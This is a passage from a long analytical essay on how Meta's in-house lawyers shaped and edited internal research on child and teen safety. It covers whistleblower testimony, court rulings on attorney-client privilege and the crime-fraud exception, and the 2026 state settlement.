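In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to news organisations, and Congress received copies. They included research finding that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three girls. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* pointed out that outsiders finally had real data on the company's effects, produced by the company itself.

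The research also contradicted Facebook's earlier answer to Congress. That August, lawmakers had asked whether its research had ever found that its products could harm young people's mental health. Facebook answered that it was "not aware of a consensus" about how much screen time was too much, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). A company that had never studied the question could truthfully have said it didn't know.

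Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, drew a similar conclusion. The day after the Wall Street Journal reported on the Instagram research, he complained to senior executives that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026). He thought Apple avoided criticism by treating such harms as its users' own responsibility. He also asked his managers whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health, Hughes and Swift (2026) reported in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*. According to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, a short news summary, Meta discussed centralising sensitive studies, outsourcing them or disbanding some teams. Managers favoured centralising.

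The emails became public in 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. They differed from what Zuckerberg told the public in an October 2021 Facebook post, where he promised that Meta would keep doing research and said he was resisting the tendency of other companies to avoid looking closely "in case you find something that could be held against you."

### The new rules

Six weeks after that post, Meta's in-house lawyers presented slides to researchers in Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual reality headsets. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) describes the slides, which whistleblowers later gave to Congress. The lawyers warned that "sensitive" topics, including children, gender, race, elections and harassment, carried publicity, policy and legal risks.

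They suggested two ways to "mitigate the risk". Researchers could conduct highly sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege, which meant copying lawyers on every email about the study, having them review all the findings, and sharing the findings only with people who needed to know. Researchers could also "be mindful" about how they framed studies and described results. They were not to write that something was "illegal" or "not compliant", or that it "violates" a law, but to leave such conclusions to lawyers.

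Much of this resembles what Google and General Motors taught their employees. A company can reasonably tell a psychologist not to announce that it has broken the law. The advice on privilege is harder to defend, because copying in a lawyer on a study of how customers experience a headset would probably not make the study legal advice.

The effect on wording went beyond legal terms. In January 2022 an employee posted an analysis of app reviews suggesting that children were driving adults out of Horizon Worlds, Meta's main social app for headsets, then open only to adults. A company official replied that anyone sharing the findings more widely should avoid "kids" and write "alleged minors with young sounding voices who may be underage". The longer phrase was more accurate, since nobody had checked the users' ages, but it also made a common complaint sound doubtful.

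In January 2023 the legal team told Reality Labs researchers in a longer memo that work might have to proceed under privilege if its results could pose "heightened regulatory, legal or media risk". Researchers were also to reword any survey question that might draw out "negative experiences or safety concerns", or flag the study for closer review. Two months later Meta promoted new approval requirements for research on social issues across the company. On an internal question-and-answer page, Meta explained that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research.

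At General Motors, lawyers and managers worried about the words engineers used to report faults. Meta's 2023 memo applied the same caution earlier in the process, to the questions that would reveal faults.

### The disclosures about virtual reality

In May 2025 four current and former Meta researchers gave Congress a joint statement and thousands of pages of internal messages, memos and presentations about virtual reality. Two others submitted sworn statements on related matters. Whistleblower Aid, the legal non-profit that had worked with Haugen, represented all six. The Washington Post published the allegations on 8 September 2025 and noted that some rested on the researchers' accounts and not on the documents.

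Two of the six testified the next day before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist by training, worked at Meta from 2018 until the company fired him in April 2024 after disputes about the restrictions. Cayce Savage, who worked there from 2019 to 2023, led research on young people in virtual reality.

Savage wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that Meta assigned her a lawyer who told her what she could and could not study. She was not allowed to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and she came to feel that pressing the matter would put her job at risk. The scrutiny grew, and she doubted that she could have published her early 2022 reports in 2023.

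She got around it with help from a product operations team, which did not face the same limits as researchers. The team helped her collect public app reviews and posts in Facebook groups. The Washington Post reports that the team found hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sexual acts, and compiled them in a 59-page document for a small group of colleagues. The rules therefore did not keep the subject out of Meta's files entirely, but they led to a collection of complaints that could not measure how common the harm was, as a survey might have.

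Savage also proposed a study called Project Horton on how to establish users' real ages. The chief technology officer approved it, and it had a budget of about $1 million. Meta cancelled it in December 2022. Savage told senators that nobody explained why, although the Post reported that a manager cited the budget. Meta said the research leaders dropped the study because the company was already developing parental controls and a request for users to confirm their birth dates. When Meta later made that request, only 41% gave the same date as before.

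In a January 2023 Meta survey, 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to physical sexual advances. These experiences had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men, according to Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*. He testified that a company lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm from future surveys. When he objected, he wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If his account is right, Meta gave up its way of measuring whether later safety features reduced this distress.

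He also testified that the reason he heard most often was that the data were too risky to hold, because an outside audit would show that Meta knew about the harm. Lawyers told him this "dozens of times" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026).

Some restrictions resemble those that data-breach lawyers use. Researchers had to let outside contractors collect their data. Sattizahn said this allowed Meta to have sensitive material erased. According to January 2023 meeting notes that Congress received, a lawyer wanted one contractor to tell participants not to share personal stories of harm. She also wanted the contractor to show her its report by screen-sharing on a video call before sending it.

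Sattizahn also testified that teams used to present sensitive findings to Zuckerberg in "Zuck reviews", but that these meetings ended after Haugen's disclosures. Managers said they didn't want a record of him reviewing such material, and from then on told researchers only that their work had gone to "leadership".

### The interview in Germany

In April 2023, Sattizahn and colleagues visited a family in western Germany to ask how they used Meta's headsets. The mother said she did not let her sons interact with strangers. Her teenage son interrupted to say that he often met strangers, and that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten.

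Sattizahn and a second researcher told the Post that their boss afterwards ordered them to delete the recording and all written notes of what the teenager had said. Meta's internal report on the research said that German parents and teenagers feared grooming in virtual reality. It did not mention that a teenager had described it happening to his brother.

Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied that the mother had consented in writing and asked to return to the subject during the interview. He and Savage also argued that these laws apply only to data collected directly from a child, or to identifying information.

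Their reading of the European law looks too narrow. The law covers information about anyone who can be identified, and the researchers had sat in the boy's home, so Meta had a plausible reason to delete the recording. But privacy law does not explain the gap in the report, which could have said, without identifying anyone, that a teenager had described adults propositioning a younger sibling.

In 2023 a Meta lawyer told a different researcher that he could not legally delete survey answers about children because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American children's privacy law, was investigating. The duty to keep records may not have covered the German interview, but Meta has not said so.

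### Meta's replies

Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit "a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, had studied young people's safety in virtual reality, and had consulted children and parents when it designed accounts for ages 10 to 12. The company said it stood by its research team's work and had steadily added protections, including parental supervision and default settings that let teenagers talk only to people they know.

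Meta said that its lawyers had long worked with researchers and that there was nothing controversial in explaining privilege. According to the company, research leaders chose the studies and set their scope, while lawyers offered advice but did not approve or reject studies and never edited results. Meta said it had changed its rules after Haugen's disclosures to make sure that research was accurate and of high quality, and that product teams used the findings.

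Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage answered that approving a study does not mean conducting it, as Project Horton had shown. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about.

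The count disproves the claim that Meta stopped studying safety, but neither witness had made that claim. It is also little evidence of which questions researchers could ask. It would be more useful to know how many proposals Meta refused or changed, and why. A week after the hearing, in a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2025), ten senators asked for every application concerning minors under Meta's "Social Issues Protocol", with the reasons for each refusal. The protocol is an extra review for studies of subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. One whistleblower had told the senators that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image.

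Savage and Meta contradict each other on whether lawyers controlled research. Savage swore that lawyers rejected topics, rewrote survey questions and removed information from reports, and that research managers told her team to defer to them. The two sides might be describing the same arrangement, because lawyers with no formal veto can still control research if every manager tells researchers to follow their advice.

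### Trial testimony and documents in 2026

Sattizahn repeated his account to juries in 2026. In February he testified in New Mexico's case that a Meta lawyer was involved "at every single stage of research", and compared her to Big Brother. MLex (2026) reports that the case ended with a $942 million penalty against Meta, though it concerned much more than Meta's research rules. In Tennessee on 11 August he said that during the German trip Meta had asked him to delete data, and that he had begun downloading documents for Congress in his hotel room. Judges in two other trials, in Los Angeles and Oakland, restricted what he could say about Meta's lawyers.

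His account has stayed broadly consistent under oath, and the slides and memos support parts of it. But he lost his job in the dispute he describes, and nobody has produced a document recording the order to delete the German interview.

In October 2026 a court filing made more internal Meta documents public. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show that Meta rebuffed its employees' efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. They also show that Meta had set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to declining mental health. That goal suggests Meta was worried about its reputation, and has no obvious connection with discovery.

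### Leaks, regulators or lawsuits

People at Meta gave several reasons for the restrictions. The first four rows below come from documents and the last two from sworn testimony.

| Date | Record | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Zuckerberg's emails | Public criticism after the leaks |
| November 2021 | Lawyers' slides | Publicity, policy and legal risk |
| January 2023 | Legal team's memo | Regulatory, legal or media risk |
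| 2023 | A lawyer's messages to a researcher | "Regulatory concerns" |
| 2022–2023 | What Savage heard from managers and lawyers | Protecting researchers from leaks; reducing risk to Meta |
| 2022–2024 | What Sattizahn heard from lawyers | An audit could show that Meta knew |

The timing suggests that the leaks set off the change. American discovery rules were the same in 2019 as in 2022, but lawyers supervised Meta's researchers far less before the leaks. If discovery exposure alone had been enough, the restrictions should have come earlier. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony PlayStation and knew people at Google, told senators that this deference to lawyers was "pure Meta", which would also point to a cause particular to Meta. However, his knowledge of other companies was limited, and Google's training on privilege makes the claim doubtful.

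But a leak also raises the risk of lawsuits, because plaintiffs learn from it which studies exist and what to ask for. Dozens of state attorneys general and many school districts have since sued Meta. Zuckerberg may have been concerned mainly with press coverage in September 2021, and his lawyers, two months later, with the lawsuits that coverage would bring.

The measures themselves are a better clue to whether the company feared leaks or legal action. Privilege does nothing to prevent a leak, since an employee can photograph a privileged report as easily as any other. Lawyers recommend it with courts and regulators in mind, as the promise of protection from "adverse parties" in the November 2021 slides shows. Limiting who sees a report helps to preserve privilege but also reduces the number of people who could leak it. Leaving a question out of a survey protects against both threats, so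 it is the least useful evidence of which one the company feared.

Fear of regulators is the motive with the most direct written evidence. In 2023 a researcher told his team's lawyer that parents kept mentioning in surveys that their children used the family headset. The lawyer offered to help him reword the survey "to avoid these types of responses". She said Meta should generally avoid collecting data showing that children under 13 were using virtual reality "due to regulatory concerns". Meta says she was only helping him keep to the approved aim of his study, which did not involve younger children. That may be true of the rewording, but the reason she gave applied beyond his study.

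The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars companies from collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. For a general-audience service, this duty depends largely on whether the company actually knows that a user is a child. In one slide, Meta employees warned that regulators might find a violation "because we know" that children under ten were on the platform. Meta therefore had a reason to stay ignorant, as in one version of Shavell's model. A rule protecting internal research from disclosure in lawsuits would not have removed that reason, because the knowledge itself would still have obliged Meta to act.

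Regulators also pushed Meta in the opposite direction. The FTC demanded information about Meta's compliance with the children's privacy law in March 2022, and within months the company began work on the accounts for 10- to 12-year-olds, with new parental controls. Lever said these added to existing protections. Savage objected that they arrived in a rush, eight years after Meta bought its headset business.

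### Project Mercury

Meta had reportedly stopped an unwelcome study before Haugen's leaks. In 2020, its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which tested the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The documents emerged through discovery in the school districts' lawsuit.

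The districts allege that Meta then shut down the research and did not publish the result. Internally, Meta attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One researcher wrote privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

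The objection about the media has some merit. People know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say so. A company that wanted the answer could have run a longer study or used measures that depended less on participants' beliefs. Stopping the work left the question open, which suited Meta.

Meta made the Project Mercury decision in 2020, before Haugen's leaks, so fear of another leak like hers cannot explain it. Fear of lawsuits could, but so could fear of bad publicity or commercial interest, and the passages that have become public do not mention litigation. Project Mercury therefore weakens the claim that the leaks alone made Meta wary of its own research, but it gives little support to the claim that discovery did.

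### A team that lawsuits helped to create

In August 2026, George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in a federal trial about a team that studied the well-being of Instagram users. He had rejoined the company in 2022 to work on that team. A manager told him that the team "exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits", according to Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). He added that what he saw there seemed to support the remark.

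If the manager was right, the prospect of lawsuits gave Meta a reason to employ people on safety, much as the penalty for not testing did for the heater company. Sattizahn described a similar motive when a senator asked him why Meta researched harm at all, saying that some of the research was necessary to create a paper trail.

Volichenko's evidence is his own recollection of one manager's opinion, and a team can be useful regardless of why it exists. He also testified that Meta often sidelined safety features when they threatened its main usage metrics.

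## Lawyers' edits to Meta's teen research and the court rulings on them

Much of the evidence about Meta's lawyers comes from former employees recalling what a lawyer or a manager told them. Four internal documents depend less on memory, because researchers wrote them to one another while lawyers were asking for changes. They date from November 2022 to July 2023 and concern research on teenagers, whereas the whistleblowers had mostly described virtual reality studies to Congress. Meta claimed that attorney-client privilege covered the documents, and judges in Washington, D.C., and California disagreed for the next ten months about who could read them.

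### Four documents that Meta took back

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over records in January 2024. The four documents were among those records. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers noticed that each one seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta, which demanded the documents back. The District's lawyers then had to argue about them from memory.

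Judge Yvonne Williams read all four messages privately. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), she writes that researchers were passing on what Meta's lawyers had said. In the first two, the lawyers wanted researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk to Meta. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on how much harmful content teenagers saw.

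The messages are researchers' second-hand accounts of what lawyers said, so they may simplify or exaggerate. Meta argued that the messages were confidential but did not challenge their accuracy.

### When privilege stops protecting advice

Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses attorney-client privilege over legal advice it sought to further a crime or fraud. Privilege exists partly so that clients will admit to bad plans and lawyers can talk them out of it. Williams quoted a remark attributed to the lawyer Elihu Root, that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop." If the client instead uses the lawyer's help to carry out the plan, there is no longer a reason to keep the conversation secret.

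The heater company could ask its lawyer whether it must notify regulators about a scorched curtain, and the answer would be privileged even if the company then broke the law. The privilege would probably not apply if the company asked how to backdate a test report.

The party that wants the documents must provide some evidence of wrongdoing, and courts differ on how much and what kind. In the District of Columbia, that party must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with the wrongdoing and that someone misused the advice. Probable cause means enough evidence to persuade a reasonable and prudent person, which is well short of proof. D.C. law also extends the exception beyond crimes and frauds to any misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system."

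Federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit, which requires stronger proof. In a 2007 case about the music-sharing service Napster, it held that a party seeking such documents in a civil lawsuit must show that the exception more likely than not applies.

The crime-fraud exception also depends on when a document was created. In September 2025, in a copyright suit that authors had brought against Meta, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document that Meta had created after the alleged crime was over. The authors had not argued that anyone was still planning or committing the crime.

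### The ruling in Washington

The District gave Williams three reasons to order Meta to return the documents, and she rejected the first two.

One argument was that Meta had described the documents too vaguely in its privilege log. Williams agreed that the log was inadequate, but she assumed the documents were privileged because she had read them herself and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged communications.

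The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege through its public statements and its researchers' testimony. In October 2021, Meta's president of global affairs denied in an interview that the company commissions research and then hides results it dislikes. The District said Meta's researchers had also contradicted their own messages under oath. Williams concluded that Meta had kept the privilege because none of these people had revealed specific legal advice. Under this reasoning, a company can publicly deny burying research and still withhold privileged messages that suggest otherwise.

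The District's third argument, the crime-fraud exception, succeeded. All four documents were written after October 2022, when a single federal court in California began handling many related lawsuits over social media's effects on young people, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Williams reasoned that lawyers had told researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability while the lawsuits were pending, and that this gave probable cause to believe Meta had used the advice to obscure that liability. On 23 October 2025 she gave Meta seven days to produce the documents.

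The judge wrote in a footnote that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had in fact committed a crime, fraud or misconduct by acting on the advice, a limit that Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) also noted. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

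Her reasoning has a gap, because lawyers for a company facing lawsuits routinely try to limit its liability, and doing so is not misconduct. The District needed more, such as evidence that the lawyers' changes had kept facts from a court, and Williams did not examine whether the earlier versions of the research still existed. But the lawyers had gone beyond advising Meta on how to defend its research and were proposing changes to the research itself, which a judge could reasonably find disturbing when the subject was children's health.

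Meta asked the judge to reconsider. She refused in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). The new deadline was 12 January (MLex, *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG*, 2026).

### The ruling in California

The plaintiffs in the California litigation sought the same four documents and cited Williams's rulings. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled discovery disputes there, had turned them down by mid-January, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, by the lawyer Michael Berman, quotes Kang's reasoning at length from an order dated in June.

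Kang treated the alleged wrongdoing as spoliation. He accepted that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose its protection, since California's professional rules forbid lawyers to give it and falsifying evidence is a crime. He then looked for signs of such advice in each document.

The first two documents concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers had discussed changing its wording, but one of them wrote that it had "ultimately" stayed the same. In the third, Kang found that the two disputed chat messages said nothing about altering evidence and at most showed a discussion with lawyers about redesigning the same study. In the fourth, however, the lawyers had suggested several changes to a set of slides, and the slides had changed.

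But Meta told Kang that it still had the earlier versions of everything. It had already produced seven versions of the MYST study, and others were in its archive. Kang concluded that nothing had been destroyed or irreversibly altered, since anyone could compare the text from before and after the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to produce the versions it had not yet turned over and let it withhold the messages about the advice.

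He said the plaintiffs could ask again if Meta did not produce the earlier versions or if they turned out not to exist, because "a fundamental premise" of his decision would then be missing. They could also ask again if the documents became public elsewhere. He attributed the conflict with Williams partly to the difference between D.C. and Ninth Circuit law. In a later ruling, dated 18 May and unsealed in June, he again ordered Meta to produce the original slides but kept an employee's messages with in-house lawyers privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

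Kang's solution suits a lawsuit fairly well. The plaintiffs see the researchers' first and final versions and can tell a jury about the difference. They do not learn why the text changed, though they can probably guess. Berman adds that Rule 37(e) would not allow sanctions either, because the earlier versions survive.

Court-ordered disclosure of drafts is less useful when lawyers change a study's design before anyone runs it. Suppose a lawyer persuades the heater engineer to cut a sentence from her report on the scorched curtains. The customer's side can still read her first draft. If the lawyer instead persuades her not to test heavier fabrics, the first draft of the test plan survives, but it contains no results. Similarly, a court can make Meta produce an early MYST proposal with all its original questions, but the proposal won't contain teenagers' answers to any questions cut before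 the survey ran.

### The appeal and the fear of chilling lawyers

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order by which a higher court corrects a lower one before the case is over. Business groups supported the request in a joint brief of 26 January, urging the court to reverse the "expansion" of the crime-fraud exception, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

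They argued that the ruling would itself chill legal advice. A large company can face the same kind of lawsuit for years while its lawyers keep reviewing new reports and surveys. If a lawyer recommends cutting a sentence because plaintiffs might misuse it, a judge who follows Williams might treat the advice as a step towards misconduct. Lawyers may then give such advice only by phone, and employees may stop asking them about research that does raise a legal problem, such as a survey that would collect information from young children.

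This is a forecast about how lawyers will behave, much like the Supreme Court's in *Hickman*. It is plausible for written advice, since data-breach lawyers reacted to *Capital One* that way. It is less clear that research would suffer if lawyers reviewed less of it. The whistleblowers complained that the lawyers were too involved, and a researcher who had to cut questions about distress from a survey might welcome a lawyer who intervened less.

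On 16 July the appeals court denied Meta's mandamus petition. Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, and Mealey's' *D.C. Panel Denies Mandamus Petition Concerning Crime-Fraud Exception* (2026) quotes the judges as seeing no "adequate basis" for the writ. Mandamus is for plain errors, so the refusal does not mean the judges would have applied the exception themselves. How far the exception reaches in D.C. remains open.

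### A different answer at the Oakland trial

The federal trial of 29 states' claims against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the multidistrict litigation. The issue came before her because the states wanted Jason Sattizahn, the former virtual reality researcher, to describe how lawyers had interfered with his work. Meta wanted an advance order barring questions about its privileged communications.

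Meta relied on a ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles, who had limited Sattizahn's testimony in an earlier trial over social media addiction. Fortune (2026) reported that he did not testify there and that the plaintiff, a young woman the court called KGM, won $6 million from Meta and Google. Gonzalez Rogers was not bound by Kuhl's ruling and pointed out that California's courts use a different standard for privilege.

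On 20 August, with the trial suspended because a juror was ill, the judge told Meta that one of its lawyers had wrongly claimed privilege for an exchange with a researcher. Good faith "may protect that lawyer from sanctions", she said, but it could not create a privilege, and she suggested that the lawyer take an ethics course, according to MLex. The next day she said more generally that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and not protected, because such communications mainly serve a business purpose, the Daily Journal reported.

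She held that one disputed exhibit consisted entirely of a Meta lawyer's legal opinion, not business advice, and was privileged, although the states had already read it. She would decide on the other exhibits one at a time.

Even if a conversation were privileged, its results would not be. She gave the example of a lawyer who tells a researcher to change report A, which the company then publishes as A1. The lawyer's message might be privileged, but the researcher could still testify about what A had contained, as long as that was not itself legal advice. This is close to Kang's approach of comparing versions, and it follows from the distinction between communications and facts in *Upjohn*. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that letting witnesses describe their research without the legal advice helps keep such disputes out of the appeals courts.

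Gonzalez Rogers also restricted the states by limiting Sattizahn to specific incidents, because she considered "trying to impugn the entire process" inappropriate. He had not been a senior employee, and she doubted that headset research was very relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

The judge's approach is much easier for plaintiffs to use than the crime-fraud exception because they do not have to show wrongdoing. If a lawyer's comments on a draft study were business advice, they were never privileged. Business and legal advice can be hard to separate, though, because lawyers often put both in one message. "Cut this figure because it will look bad" is probably business advice, while "Asking this question would break children's privacy law" is legal advice. The judge made her remarks from the bench in a trial that ended early, so no appeals court has reviewed them.

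### The chat of 7 July 2023

Kang had ruled that parts of a chat among members of Instagram's teen well-being team were privileged. On 25 August Gonzalez Rogers overruled him because Meta had redacted lawyers' business advice as if it were legal advice. Ashley Simonsen, one of Meta's lawyers, objected strongly. The states saw the full text for the first time that day and showed it to the jury, according to MLex (2026).

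The chat is almost certainly the fourth document in the D.C. case, because it took place on 7 July 2023, the date of the latest of those documents, and concerns lawyers' changes to slides about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. If so, three judges treated the same messages in three different ways. Williams assumed they were privileged and applied the exception, Kang upheld the privilege and rejected the exception, and Gonzalez Rogers found that the redacted parts were never privileged.

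The team was preparing the slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. One company lawyer started editing them, and at least five others joined in. The lawyers changed "Teens and parents are worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. They also removed figures showing that teenagers on Instagram saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at about 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate.

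One member of the team wrote, "Shoot, she's tearing apart some of our strongest slides." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, thought the changes "could change the outcome of the discussions" and asked whether the legal department wanted the team to share the slides at all. A colleague, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" that led back to information shown to leaders who might have to testify. She later copied in an in-house lawyer's instruction that, if the deck was for Eulenstein or anyone above him, the team should get it "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam".

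That instruction is the most direct written link in the Meta record between an edit to safety research and the fear of lawsuits. It came from a lawyer and named Mosseri and Eulenstein as the people whose exposure it was meant to limit, whereas Palatino's "paper trail" remark was only a guess. The lawyer was apparently concerned about what an opponent could later prove the two had known. Sattizahn described a similar worry about Zuckerberg's meetings with researchers.

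Another member of the team, Cristina Foung, wrote that the point was instead "to avoid more facebook files", meaning the Wall Street Journal's articles based on Frances Haugen's leaks. She may have been partly right, since a leaked deck could have embarrassed Meta as well as helped its opponents. But the lawyer mentioned litigation, and the states, whose investigation was already well advanced, sued a few months later.

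### Meta's answer

In testimony the same day, Mosseri said the chat was "all news to me". He said he was not surprised that people were careful about what reached his desk, but that he had never encouraged them to bring him less. He described legal review as a way to make sure every kind of expert had a say on complicated issues, particularly compliance.

Fogu accepted that the lawyers had made significant changes but disputed the importance of some, telling the states' lawyer that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing. He also said that the team had moved whatever the lawyers cut from the opening slides to a later part of the presentation. The meeting with Mosseri then led to Instagram Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Meta launched in 2024 and that Fogu called "an even better solution".

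If Fogu is right about the deck, the executives received the figures and the lawyers only weakened the opening. Comparing the first and final slides could test that. Mosseri's surprise does not test it, because he may have been talking about the lawyers' involvement rather than the figures.

The launch of Teen Accounts is some evidence that the edits did not stop Meta from acting. But it doesn't show that the edits made no difference, because nobody knows what the executives would have decided, or how soon, if they had read the original slides. At the time, Fogu thought the changes might affect the outcome. People outside Meta lost information. Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, suggested to Fogu that the comparisons between teenagers and adults had not been public before Fogu's testimony. Fogu replied that they might have come out in some other way.

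Meta's staff still wrote candidly, though. The jury saw a 2023 document that called Meta's cautious way of promoting its safety tools "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Another reported that only 33% of teenagers knew about the "Take a Break" reminder. A third, which listed Fogu as its lead author, described how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he could not remember writing it. Meta's lawyer also used a 2023 email to Mosseri and Eulenstein about a "refreshed vision for teen protection" as evidence that the company took the subject seriously.

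So the lawyers' control was incomplete, and the evidence of editing is strongest for material on its way to senior executives. Editing probably mattered most for safety there, because those executives could approve product changes.

### The settlement

Meta and the states announced a settlement on 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified. A deal covering 51 states and territories and ten years of payments almost certainly took more than a night to negotiate, so the dates alone are not evidence that the chat prompted it.

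Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). It will pay another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections for young people. Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after a hearing where she also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege.

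Most of the settlement's terms concern Meta's products. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing those users how many likes a post has. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also try to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13. This requirement changes Meta's incentives on a subject where one of its lawyers had advised against collecting data.

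The terms also include an injunction that forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, so a gap between its research and its public claims could now put it in breach of a court order. An independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly, and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general.

The auditor could let regulators learn about a problem without first suing and spending years in discovery. Someone outside Meta would then read its researchers' studies while they could still affect the product. But if Meta could claim privilege and redact the auditor's copy of a research deck as freely as it redacted the July 2023 chat, the auditor might see little more than the states did before the trial.

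The District of Columbia joined the settlement, which probably ends its lawsuit and the chance of a full appeal of Williams's reading of the crime-fraud exception.

### Meta's other privilege claims

The four documents were a tiny part of what Meta had withheld. In March 2026, the school districts and attorneys general told the court that Meta had removed more than 73,841 documents from its privilege logs and produced them months after fact discovery closed. They planned to ask for sanctions, according to Atkins (2026), *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*.

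That is nearly twice the number of documents on which Google gave up or narrowed its claims in the advertising case. Without the total number of documents on Meta's logs, we cannot calculate an error rate to compare with Apple's 42%. Correcting the logs late is better than never correcting them, but lawyers normally question witnesses before that deadline, so these documents probably came too late to be used in questioning, as some of Google's did.

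During the trial the states asked for a new review of all of Meta's privilege claims. Gonzalez Rogers had found that a Meta lawyer applied the wrong standard to one document, and the states argued that it was "logically impossible" for the mistake to have happened only once, Law360 reported. Slothouber had gone further, accusing Meta of "scrubbing" its internal records to hide what the lawyers did, which remains an allegation. The judge had responded that she would ask Kang whether the states were overreaching or Meta was producing too little.

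The settlement did not end the private lawsuits. On 2 September, lawyers for injured users made the same complaint and asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert, to check Meta's privilege claims, because the judge had called some of Meta's redactions of trial exhibits "entirely inappropriate".

On 22 September the judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. Mehta had similarly left Google to recheck its own emails in 2022. The plaintiffs had accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation that lawyers use in privilege logs. The hats may have been just an office joke, but they suggest that the abbreviation was familiar well beyond the legal department.

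## What studies have measured about lawsuits and candour

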